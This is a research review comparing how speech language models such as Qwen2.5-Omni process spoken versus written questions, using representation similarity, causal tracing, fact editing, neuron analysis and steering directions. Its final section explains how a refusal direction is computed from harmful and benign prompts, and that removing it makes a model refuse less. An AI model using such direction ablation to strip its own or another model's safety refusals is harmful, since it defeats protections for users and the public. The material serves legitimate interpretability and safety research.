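A model can represent the spoken and written forms of a question similarly and still answer them differently. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, first posted in March 2026 and heavily revised in October, Ming-Hao Hsu and five co-authors ran the same questions through a model in both forms. At each layer, they measured how similar the representations were and how strongly the model favoured the right answer. They worked mostly on Qwen2.5-Omni but also tested MiniCPM-o, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, which are all encoder-and-adapter models.

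### Two benchmarks and a cascade

The first benchmark has 1,000 spoken reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. They ask which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order, whether a series of steps leads back to the start, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or who is telling the truth. The second benchmark, SpeechMMLU, has four-option knowledge questions on subjects such as anatomy. The cascade transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the transcript to the same language model.

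| Benchmark | Written question | Spoken question | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| SpeechMMLU | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |

The cascade recovers more than half of the score the model loses on BBH when the question is spoken, but on SpeechMMLU it scores 11 points lower than the model working directly from speech.

Transcription errors are unlikely to explain the cascade's 14-point loss on SpeechMMLU relative to written questions. In samples of 200 recordings, Whisper's word error rate averaged 4.65% on BBH and 3.28% on SpeechMMLU, so the cascade does worse on the benchmark with better transcripts. At least half of the sampled SpeechMMLU transcripts had no errors. To cause the whole loss, errors would have to change the answers to more than a quarter of the other questions from right to wrong.

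The format of the transcript is a more likely cause. Even when every word is correct, a transcript can differ from the written question in its punctuation, line breaks and option labels. This should matter more for a question with four options than for the mostly yes-or-no questions in BBH, where the model presumably gets the benefit of text without losing much structure. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Whisper becomes less stable when a recording contains both a question and its answer choices. The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't separate the effects of transcription from those of format.

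The cascade's loss isn't typical of knowledge questions either. Wang and colleagues report that on another spoken multiple-choice test, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.1%, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 61.5%.

### Pairing speech positions with text tokens

To compare the representations token by token, the researchers had to decide which speech positions belong to which text token. Xiang and colleagues took the most similar position wherever it occurred. Dynamic time warping adds the rule that the matches must move forward through both sequences. If c(i, j) is the cost of pairing speech position i with text token j, here based on cosine similarity, the cheapest path that ends with this pair costs:

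D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The algorithm fills in a table of these costs and then traces the cheapest path back from the last pair to the first. An invented example with five speech positions and two tokens shows what the rule does:

| Similarity to | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
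| "car" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If distance is 1 minus the similarity, the path with the lowest total distance assigns positions 1 to 3 to "red" and positions 4 and 5 to "car". Position 5 is slightly more similar to "red", but the path can't return to an earlier word.

The researchers then average the speech states assigned to each token, so each token has one speech vector and one text vector. They choose the pairs using a single reference layer, layer 10 for SpeechMMLU and layer 20 for BBH. This is slightly circular, because they select pairs for their similarity and then measure how similar those pairs are. In the March version, reference layers 5, 10 and 20 gave much the same result, while layer 0 gave less stable results.

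### Centred kernel alignment

The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X contain the speech vectors for one question at one layer, with one row per token, and let Y contain the text vectors. Then:

K = X Xᵀ and L = Y Yᵀ

CKA = ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ / (‖K̃‖ ‖L̃‖)

Each entry of K is the dot product of the speech vectors for two tokens, so K shows how similar the tokens are to one another. L does the same for text. The tilde means that the rows and columns are centred to average zero, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two centred similarity tables. It is averaged over 100 questions.

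Suppose the text vectors for "Paris" and "London" are similar, and both differ from the vector for "banana". CKA gives a high score if the speech vectors for the three words are related in the same way, wherever they lie in the space. As with SVCCA, rotating all the speech vectors or doubling their length doesn't change the score. CKA can also compare any speech layer with any text layer.

### Agreement in the middle, separation at the end

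In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text representations have high CKA across a broad band of middle layers. According to the March version, each speech layer in this band resembled about six text layers on SpeechMMLU. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the last speech layer most resembled text layer 22 of 28.

To track the answer, the researchers apply the logit lens at the position where the model is about to answer. The margin at layer ℓ is the score of the correct option minus the score of its strongest competitor:

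margin(ℓ) = z_ℓ(correct option) − max z_ℓ(wrong option)

If the correct option scores 5.1 and the highest-scoring wrong option scores 4.6, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means a wrong option scores higher than the correct one.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margins for speech and text separate in layers 23 to 28, where the paper reports a crossover contrast of +0.365. So the model can represent the spoken and written versions of a question similarly in its middle layers and still favour different answers.

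Part of this separation follows from how the researchers group the questions. If they select questions that the model gets right in writing and wrong in speech, the final margins should differ in that direction almost by definition. The layer at which the margins separate is more informative, because it comes after the layers where the representations match.

The margin is also an imperfect guide to the model's answer. On questions where MiniCPM-o's answer was scored as correct for text but wrong for speech, the speech margin over the last six layers was still positive, meaning that the correct option was ahead on average. The speech margin averaged 1.56 on SpeechMMLU, compared with 4.65 for text, and 0.45 on BBH, compared with 1.92 for text. Between 17% and 33% of MiniCPM-o's answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so some of these errors may be due to formatting.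 The March version, which used a compressed copy of the model, reported speech margins near zero or below.

On individual questions, the model can even give the correct answer a higher probability in speech than in text. Two adjective-order questions that Qwen2.5-Omni had earlier answered correctly only in writing were re-examined. On one, the correct option's probability at the last layer was 0.90 for text and 0.22 for speech. On the other, it was 0.35 for text and 0.90 for speech.

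Speech and text representations can have high CKA and still differ in ways that change the answer. If the representation of a spoken question about the third cranial nerve blurs "third" but matches the text version on every other token, CKA will hardly fall, but the model may describe the wrong nerve. The March version argued that the necessary information was still present, because probes could identify a question's subject even when the model's answer was wrong. But identifying that a question is about anatomy is much easier than identifying which nerve it is about.

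Making speech statistically more like text at the model's input doesn't help. Giving the adapter's output in Qwen2.5-Omni the same mean and standard deviation as text embeddings lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on BBH and from 70.2% to 23.0% on SpeechMMLU, which is slightly worse than guessing. The early layers have learned to work with the adapter's usual output, so this result is better evidence of that dependence than of what causes the gap.

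### Attention spread over speech

The researchers' preferred explanation is that speech input is long and spreads a word's meaning over many positions, so the model has to collect it from all of them and may end up with a weaker signal for the right answer.

The March version used SpeechMMLU to measure how the position that produces the answer distributes its attention. 90% of the attention went to 8 tokens when the question was written and to 101 positions when it was spoken. The most attended position received 64% of the attention in text and 11% in speech.

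These medians exaggerate the difference, partly because for each question the researchers picked the attention head and layer where speech and text differed most. The 8 text tokens make up 8.3% of their input and the 101 speech positions make up 12.3% of theirs, so most of the twelvefold difference comes from speech inputs having more positions. A measure of spread that adjusts for length was still higher for speech, at 0.66 compared with 0.36 for text.

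The revised paper adds an intervention that changes how the late layers distribute attention while keeping the input and the number of tokens the same. This changes the separation between the answer codes, the labels that stand for the options. Attention in these layers therefore has a causal effect on how strongly the model separates the answers.

Greater separation between the options' scores does not necessarily make the model's answer correct, however. Suppose option A scores 3 and option B, the correct answer, scores 2. Raising A to 4 doubles the gap but favors the wrong answer even more. The researchers therefore claim only an effect on separation. Their explanation has three steps: longer input spreads attention, spread attention weakens separation, and weaker separation causes wrong answers. The intervention tests the second step, but the third remains unconfirmed.

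### Models with weak or unspecific similarity

Qwen2-Audio fails earlier, in a pattern the researchers call representation failure. For speech layers 10 to 21, the highest CKA with any text layer was 0.07 on SpeechMMLU and 0.13 on BBH. Similarity rose only near the end, to 0.45 and 0.66 at the last layer. On SpeechMMLU, the model scored 43 points lower on spoken questions than on written ones, and its spoken accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing.

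Its gap on BBH was only 2.2 points, although the representations matched poorly there too. The probability of the correct option, read from each layer, stayed close to 50% for both written and spoken questions, so accuracy had little room to fall when the questions were spoken. The small gap therefore doesn't show that a poor match is harmless.

In LLaMA-Omni, by contrast, nearly all the speech and text representations look similar. CKA was between 0.40 and 0.66 on SpeechMMLU and between 0.51 and 0.82 on BBH, and every speech layer on SpeechMMLU best matched the same text layer, layer 15. Yet on the SpeechMMLU questions that LLaMA-Omni got right only in text, the late margins averaged +3.04 for text and −1.50 for speech. As with MiniCPM-o, unreadable answers complicate the comparison, since 114 of the 300 spoken answers on each benchmark had no readable option.

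Weak similarity between speech and text representations in the middle layers may well prevent a model from using the knowledge stored in its text model, as seems to happen in Qwen2-Audio. Strong similarity clearly isn't enough for good answers. The comparison can't establish more than that, because it covers four models that differ in many other ways.

### Making the speech shorter

If length is the problem, shortening the input should help. In one condition, the researchers sped up the BBH recordings by a factor of 1.2 without changing the pitch. In another, they cut out silences. Each change shortened the audio by about 17%. In a third condition, they merged similar tokens inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which reduced the sequence to 56% of its original length.

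The experiments used two protocols. In the first, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens, and it answered 178 questions correctly when they were written but incorrectly when they were spoken. Shortening the speech corrected only some of these errors. The second protocol used identical instructions for written questions, recordings and transcripts, with a limit of 256 tokens. The model made 233 speech-only errors under this protocol, and the table shows what happened to them and to the other questions.

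| Change | Speech-only errors repaired | All errors repaired | Correct answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 61.5% |
| Faster speech | 113 of 233 | 151 | 129 | 63.7% |
| Silence removed | 104 of 233 | 139 | 126 | 62.8% |
| Tokens merged | 99 of 233 | 139 | 154 | 60.0% |
| Cascade | 181 of 233 | 219 | 119 | 71.5% |

The changes repaired 42% to 48% of the speech-only errors but also broke many correct answers, and none of the three net effects on accuracy was distinguishable from zero. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes the model's answers will turn some wrong ones into right ones. Slowing the recordings down by the same factor would be a useful control.

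The repairs are fragile, as one Web of Lies question about who is telling the truth shows. Under the 1,024-token protocol, faster speech corrected Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answer. The model already answered correctly at normal speed under the shared instructions.

Token merging improves accuracy least, even though it shortens the sequence most. In the March version, a range of merging settings changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.5 points, while the cascade, which also replaces the sound with text, gained ten points. Sequence length is probably not the whole problem, but these results don't rule it out, because merging could remove useful information along with the redundant positions.

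### Length

Text models perform worse on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models got worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could recite all the relevant evidence exactly. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on written SpeechMMLU questions fell from 73.9% to 51.2% when every word appeared eight times in a row. But such text is very unusual as well as long, and speech doesn't repeat whole words.

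*Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept the text model Qwen3-4B frozen and varied the rate of speech tokens from 50 to 2.08 per second. The total stayed at 600 bits per second, so each token carried 12 bits at the highest rate and 288 at the lowest. Transcripts of the same recordings average 3.32 text tokens per second. Spoken question answering worked best at 4.17 speech tokens per second, combined with training that brought speech and text together in the middle layers. Speech recognition was worse at very high and very low rates than at rates in between.

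So length matters when everything else is held fairly constant. Unlike the merging experiment, this one trained a new input component for each rate, so the system could learn to use the shorter sequence. But the difference in recognition was modest, with word error rates on the harder recordings ranging from 6.0% to 8.2% across all the rates.

### Who is telling the truth

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) breaks the BBH scores down by task. In their set-up, Qwen2.5-Omni's gap came almost entirely from Web of Lies. A typical question says that Alexis tells the truth, that Shenna says Alexis tells the truth, and so on down a chain, then asks whether the last person tells the truth. The paper also tests prompts that set out the steps for each task. The Web of Lies prompt told the model to list the people and write down each claim before reasoning.

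| Task | Written | Spoken | Written, structured prompt | Spoken, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 72.0% | 73.2% | 83.2% | 62.4% |
| Navigation | 52.8% | 58.0% | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| Sport | 56.4% | 55.6% | 77.6% | 61.6% |
| Web of Lies | 86.8% | 52.8% | 95.6% | 69.2% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder blurs the details needed to keep track of who said what, but that most other reasoning survives. The claim about other reasoning is doubtful. Without the structured prompts, the model was close to guessing on written navigation and sport questions, so no gap between text and speech could appear. With the prompts, gaps of 16 points on sport and 21 on adjective order appeared, and the overall gap grew from 7.1 to 15.9 points. Navigation was an exception. The model got about 80% right in both forms, so the extra length of speech doesn't always reduce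 accuracy.

Mishearing could explain wrong answers in Web of Lies, because many of the names are unusual. In the Whisper sample, the word error rate was 9.7% for this task and about 3% for the other three. To test this, Hsu and colleagues replaced every name in the written questions with a random string, which lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. But each name must have received the same string throughout a question, or the puzzle would have been unsolvable. The test therefore shows that odd names do little harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of hearing "Ka" as "Cass" in one sentence and "Kai" in the next.

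Phi-4-Multimodal's answers suggest another cause. It wrote out its reasoning for written Web of Lies questions, but 97% of its answers to spoken ones were shorter than 30 characters. The structured prompt raised its accuracy on speech from 50.8% to 75.2%. Perhaps its training taught it to answer speech briefly, in which case much of the gap between its text and speech accuracy on this task came from not writing out its reasoning.

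Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that training affects how well a model answers spoken questions. Asking their version of Phi-4-Multimodal to reason step by step raised its average score on spoken questions from 63.2% to 70.1% but barely changed its score on written ones. Further training raised the spoken score to 79.6% without making the model better at recognising speech, since its word error rate stayed at about 4.2%.

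### Text with a trace of the voice

Cui and colleagues changed the input by giving their model, TextPro-SLM, a transcript as ordinary text tokens plus one vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. Both come from WhisperPro, a version of Whisper that the researchers also trained to help reconstruct the sound, so that its internal states would keep more of the voice. They then used distillation, training the text model to give the answers that the original text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to the same transcripts.

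Cui and colleagues measure the gap relative to the original text model's score on written questions, so their figures also include any loss in a model's text ability caused by speech training. The averages cover six question-answering benchmarks and three levels of mathematics.

| System | Average gap, six benchmarks | Average gap, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.1 | 19.7 |
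| Kimi-Audio | 3.5 | 29.2 |
| Whisper and the original text model | 4.3 | – |
| WhisperPro and the original text model | 3.6 | – |
| TextPro-SLM without distillation | 13.3 | – |

The most striking results are in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Omni scored 32.6 points below the text model on college questions and TextPro-SLM scored 10.9 points below it. This fits the idea that the form of the input causes much of the gap. But TextPro-SLM's input is much shorter than ordinary speech input, lacks most of the acoustic detail, and contains words a recogniser has already identified, so we can't tell from this result which of these changes helped.

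The lower rows suggest that training also affects the gap. Giving WhisperPro's transcripts to the unmodified text model left a gap of 3.6 points, slightly larger than Qwen2.5-Omni's. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from training the text model. That training included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, which may have helped with the benchmarks whether the questions were spoken or written. Without distillation, the model trained only on tasks about the speaker's voice, and its gap rose to 13.3 points even though its input was still text.

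Acoustic detail seems to do little harm in this design. When Cui and colleagues added a voice vector for every five text tokens instead of one for the whole question, the average gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.1 points. But these vectors are averages taken from a recogniser and contain far less of the sound than the hundreds of positions that Qwen2.5-Omni receives.

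## Whether facts and languages use the same components in both modalities

A model can represent speech and text similarly in its middle layers and still answer them differently, so comparing representations doesn't reveal which parts of the network produce the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the components that retrieve a fact or choose a language, and checked whether spoken and written input depend on the same ones.

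### Corrupting a subject and restoring one state

The main method is activation patching, also called causal tracing. To find out where a model retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers run it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", so the model no longer knows what the sentence is about.
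3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but copy one saved state back into its place, such as the output of one feed-forward network at one position.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of the right answer that it brings back:

IE = P(answer, corrupted with one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The indirect effect is then 0.30, which means that restoration recovered 0.30 of the 0.75 that the noise removed. Researchers repeat this measurement for every layer and position and average the results over many facts.

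*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method on GPT models in 2022. They traced the recall of facts mainly to feed-forward networks in the middle layers. The effect was strongest at the last token of the subject, where the model has first received the whole name. Attention in later layers also mattered at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

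### Spoken facts in SpiritLM

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, repeated the experiment on SpiritLM, an interleaved model built from Llama-2-7B with HuBERT speech tokens. They started with almost 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues had used, and converted the prompts to speech with a synthesizer. SpiritLM always answered in text. They kept the facts it answered correctly or nearly correctly, and the published traces cover 754 prompts.

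The researchers had to find the subject in a recording before they could add noise to it. They used forced alignment, which resembles dynamic time warping but matches slices of audio to the letters of a known transcript. This gives the start and end time of each word, and so identifies its speech tokens.

With written prompts, SpiritLM showed nearly the same pattern as the original Llama model, so the speech training had left the text mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, but the feed-forward and attention components still had some effect around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism transfers only partially from text to speech.

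### Why a shared mechanism could look weak

The trace may be weak partly because speech takes up many positions. If "Tower" is one token in text, restoring its state restores the whole word. The spoken word may take up ten positions, so restoring one of them restores only a small part of the word.

Suppose that restoring all ten speech positions would raise the probability of "Paris" by 0.30, the same as in text. The average indirect effect per position is then 0.03, whether all ten contribute equally or one position holds the whole word and has the full effect of 0.30. Modica and colleagues combined the effects of the speech tokens belonging to each text token. If they averaged them, the trace would be ten times weaker in speech than in text, even though the mechanism is the same.

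The second case is quite plausible, because Sternberg and colleagues usually found the spoken word at only one or two of its positions. Restoring all of a word's positions together would make the comparison fairer. If the trace stayed weak, token rates could not explain why.

The size of an indirect effect also depends on how confident the model is without noise. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.30 in speech without noise and noise lowers it to 0.05, restoring a state is unlikely to raise it by more than 0.25. Dividing each indirect effect by the probability lost to the noise would correct for this.

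Errors in the speech or the alignment could also weaken the trace. Whisper's smallest versions transcribe names poorly, and the one used to check the synthesized prompts had a word error rate of 19%. But keeping only the facts that SpiritLM answered should remove many badly pronounced prompts, and the researchers inspected the word boundaries by hand.

Modica and colleagues say they can't tell whether the weak trace comes from noise, from the mapping between speech and text tokens, or from the model. They suspect a growing difference in magnitude between speech and text vectors and cite Xiang and colleagues, whose measurements don't clearly show one.

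### Facts in an encoder-and-adapter model

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern for spoken facts in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. They traced 350 facts through Qwen2-Audio, using prompts such as "Metropolitan France's capital" and restoring up to nine neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring feed-forward networks had the largest effect in the middle layers of the text model, as in text-only models. Restoring attention had smaller effects, spread over more layers.

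This suggests that spoken input can use the usual site for facts. But the study has no matching traces for written prompts, so the strength of the effect can't be compared with text. The wider window may also explain part of the difference from SpiritLM.

Chung and colleagues also found large effects in the late layers of the audio encoder, and concluded that the encoder and the text model store facts jointly. A simpler explanation is that the noise enters at the start of the encoder, so restoring a later encoder state gives the text model back the information about who or what the sentence is about. That would raise the probability of the right answer even if the encoder stored no facts.

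They then tried to change facts, for example by making "Lyon" the capital of France. Their method treats a layer as a matrix W that turns a key k, the vector for the subject, into an output that leads to the answer. If v is the output that would lead to the new answer, the edit adds this matrix to W:

Δ = R kᵀ (k kᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where R = v − Wk

R is the change needed in the output, and λ keeps the edit small. The table shows results on 500 spoken prompts, as percentages.

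| Layer edited | New answer preferred | New answer preferred for paraphrases | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.2 |
| One in the audio encoder | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| One in the text model | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| One in each | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.7 |

Editing the audio encoder worked about as well as editing the text model and did less damage to related facts. But typed questions never pass through the encoder, so editing it can't change their answers. The edit presumably changes what the text model receives when someone says "France", without changing the fact itself.

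### Would an edit made on text work on speech?

Chung and colleagues calculated all their edits from spoken prompts, so they didn't test whether an edit made on text carries over. The formula does indicate what this would require. For a single key it simplifies to Δ = R kᵀ / (‖k‖² + λ), so if k comes from a written prompt and s is the key for the same subject in speech, the edit changes the output for speech by:

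Δs = R (k · s) / (‖k‖² + λ)

If the two keys are equally long and λ is small, the fraction of the change that reaches speech is their cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.4, speech gets 40% of the change, which might or might not be enough to alter the answer. High similarity is only useful if the keys for other subjects are less similar to the edited key, because otherwise the edit would change their facts too.

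Nobody seems to have directly tested whether facts and languages use the same components in speech and text. The nearest published evidence comes from Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni for ten epochs on 14,267 written questions and answers from PopQA, a collection of facts about people, places and works. Afterwards, the model answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when they were typed and 15.2% when a synthesizer read them aloud.

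Misheard questions alone can't explain a gap this large. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 facts, the researchers compared several interventions meant to help the model with speech. The model had learned all the facts from text, but the researchers scored the interventions on 201 spoken questions that they had not used to fit them.

| Change | Exact answers to spoken questions |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
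| Add the average difference between text and speech states | 52.2% |
| Add a learned correction that depends on the question | 62.2% |
| Transcribe with Whisper and ask in text | 69.2% |
| Train the whole model on the spoken questions | 98.0% |

The second row is the most informative. For 600 questions, the researchers compared the hidden state after layer 20 at the end of the typed and spoken prompts, and averaged the difference. They then added this one vector to the state for every spoken question. The same vector can't contain the answers to different questions, so the model must already have had much of what it needed to find them.

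Other measurements agree. After subtracting the average speech and text states, the researchers matched each spoken question to the most similar of 600 typed ones. The match was correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% for guessing. So the speech state often identified the question, even though the model usually failed to answer it.

But the prompt formats also differed. The typed questions used the plain question-and-answer format from training, and the spoken ones used the model's usual audio format. Ten epochs of training in one format could easily tie the facts to it, and the average difference would then partly correct for the format. Typed questions in the audio format would be a good control.

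The constant vector also helped less in the large experiment, where a trained version of it raised accuracy from 15.0% to 29.9% on 2,847 questions. Developers who update a speech model with written facts can't assume that the model will give the new answers in conversation. A targeted edit might carry over better or worse than this training did.

### Language-selective neurons

Researchers can test languages differently, by looking for individual neurons that respond to a particular language, such as German or Japanese, and checking whether they do so in both speech and text. Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) did this in SeamlessM4T and Qwen2-Audio in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*. SeamlessM4T is a translation model with separate encoders for speech and text that share one text decoder. They used speech synthesized in the same voice for German,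 Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese.

They define a neuron as one number in an intermediate vector, and score it by average precision. To score a neuron for German, they rank all the sentences by how active the neuron is, highest first. For each German sentence, they calculate what proportion of the sentences from the top of the ranking down to that one are German. The score is the average of these proportions. For example, if there are two German sentences and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A neuron that ranks all the German sentences first scores 1.

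To find neurons that represent the input language, Nakai and colleagues had the models translate speech and text into English, so the output language was always the same. They picked the 1,000 best neurons for each language, separately for speech and text, and repeated this after different numbers of output tokens. They then counted how many of each language's speech neurons were also among the text neurons for any of the five languages, and vice versa.

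| Model | Output tokens | Neurons in both speech and text sets | Random neurons in both sets | Overlap that is within the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 1 | 5% | 14% | 57% |
| SeamlessM4T | 6 | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| SeamlessM4T | 11 | 7% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1 | 45% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6 | 46% | 15% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 11 | 47% | 14% | 100% |

The last column converts the paper's chance-corrected scores back into percentages, and an even spread over all pairs of languages would give 20%.

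In Qwen2-Audio, nearly half of the neurons that respond to spoken German also respond to written German, and none of them belong to the text set for another language. In SeamlessM4T, by contrast, the speech and text sets overlap less than random sets from the same layers and components, so its decoder seems to represent the input language largely separately for speech and text. The few shared neurons favour the same language in both modalities at first, but by the sixth token more of the overlap is between related languages, such as Spanish and French.

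Nakai and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from Qwen2-Audio's encoder, which was taken from Whisper and had already learned to connect speech with text. SeamlessM4T's speech encoder initially learned from speech alone. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in overall design, and comparing only two models can't separate these causes.

### Changing the output language

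A neuron can respond to a language without affecting which language the model writes. To find neurons that affect the output language, Nakai and colleagues had the models transcribe speech, so that the output language varied. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. They then fixed these neurons at their typical values for another language, first while the models transcribed speech and then while the models repeated written text.

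The table shows the percentage of output tokens in the script of the new language, using neurons selected after 11 output tokens.

| Change of language | SeamlessM4T, speech | SeamlessM4T, text | Qwen2-Audio, speech | Qwen2-Audio, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Chinese | 85.8 | 31.7 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| French to Chinese | 89.5 | 50.9 | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| German to Japanese | 83.3 | 22.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
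| Chinese to German | 95.6 | 59.0 | 7.5 | 24.9 |
| Japanese to German | 95.4 | 77.1 | 5.0 | 34.9 |

In SeamlessM4T, neurons identified using speech input also clearly affect the output when the input is text. Across all the language pairs tested, their effect was on average about half as large for text as for speech, while random neurons had almost no effect. So a model can represent the input language separately for speech and text and still share some of the neurons that control the output language. This sharing is not very surprising, because the same decoder writes text in both tasks.

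Qwen2-Audio has far more overlap between its input-language neurons, but the intervention worked less well on it. Changes from German or French to Chinese had similar effects in speech and text. The intervention did nothing useful in the last two cases in the text column, since random neurons gave even higher scores of 35.0 and 46.6.

Output in the right script isn't always a good sentence. When the researchers read a sample of SeamlessM4T's outputs for German and Chinese, half of the altered transcripts had collapsed into repetition. In one Qwen2-Audio example, the altered transcript was fluent Chinese, but the text task produced only an unrelated Chinese phrase.

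### Directions taken from text

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering direction extracted from text also works on speech. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal sometimes transcribe Russian, Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters, even when the prompt specifies the script. The researchers had each model translate 30 written English sentences, extracted a direction for the correct script from its hidden states, and added this direction while the model transcribed speech.

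Phi-4-Multimodal's character error rate for Russian fell from 91.4% to 62.2%, largely because it used the right alphabet more often. Its error rate for Arabic rose slightly, from 100.6% to 102.4%. Qwen2-Audio's error rate fell from 45.9% to 40.5% for Arabic and from 46.6% to 44.1% for Hindi, but hardly changed for Russian.

A direction for step-by-step reasoning also transferred from text to speech. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 written mathematics problems, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and averaged the difference between the hidden states. They added this direction to the last few layers while the models answered spoken questions in mathematics and science. Each model's average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points over the instruction alone, with a mean gain of 2.5 points. A direction computed from the same problems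 read aloud raised accuracy by 1.4 points. They didn't test a random direction, so some of these small gains could come from disturbing the model or from tuning the strength of the added direction.

Like the language-control neurons, these directions affect how a model writes its answer. Other researchers have tested refusal in the same way. These results don't show that the model retrieves facts from the same place for speech and text.

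### Learning from examples

A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) found that text models condense these examples into a hidden state, called a task vector, that researchers can copy into the model as it processes a prompt without examples. At giving the next letter of the alphabet, Pythia-12B scored 15% without examples, 76% with examples and 96% with the copied vector instead.

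Task vectors can carry over from text to images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024), the model Idefics2 answered questions about images with 69% accuracy after receiving a task vector from text examples. It scored 63% with those examples in its prompt and 0% with neither the vector nor the examples. There seems to be no published equivalent for speech.

The closest work on speech concerns induction heads, which text models use to learn from examples. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated pattern. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) looks for these heads in SpiritLM as the model learns from examples to read sentences aloud. The paper ranks the heads by how strongly they match earlier tokens, separately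 for speech and text.

Of the top 50 attention heads for speech, 25 were also in the top 50 for text. SpiritLM's text model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share only two or three. Removing the top 50 for either speech or text greatly reduced the model's ability to produce the right words, while removing random heads had little effect.

Removing the 25 heads specific to speech did almost as much damage as removing all 50 on the speech list. Removing the 25 heads specific to text did less. This may be because the task requires spoken output, and removing heads that continue speech patterns could damage the model's speech in general. Testing the same heads on a task with spoken examples and written answers would help distinguish damage to learning from the examples from damage to producing speech.

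## Whether a refusal direction found on text works on speech

Directions for script and for step-by-step reasoning carry over at least partly from text to speech. Refusal is a more consequential case. Speech language models usually contain text models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests, and most methods for studying refusal were developed on text. If a direction measured on written requests also matters when the request is spoken, those methods remain useful for speech.

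### A direction from two averages

To find such a direction, researchers run a model on many harmful prompts and many benign ones, and save the hidden state at the last position of each prompt. They average the states of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The dot product h · r measures how far a hidden state h lies towards the harmful side. Researchers can remove the component of h along r, or add more of it, and see whether the model refuses less or more often.

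*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) popularized the method by reporting that one such direction controls refusal in text chat models. That account is probably too simple, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

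The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two groups of prompts. If the harmful prompts were all commands and the benign ones all questions, r would partly reflect the difference between commands and questions.

### Layers on which refusal depends

Foo and Lee (2026) applied this method to speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They took 588 harmful prompts from three standard safety tests and paired each with a benign prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for malware with a question about how security staff contain it. They then converted all the prompts to audio with a speech synthesizer.

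To measure refusal, they looked only at the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to begin with words like "I'm" or "Sorry", and other answers with words like "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin compares the total probability of the two lists:

G = log [ P(refusal openers) / P(compliance openers) ]

In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful recordings, which corresponds to refusal openers being about 940 times as likely as compliance openers.

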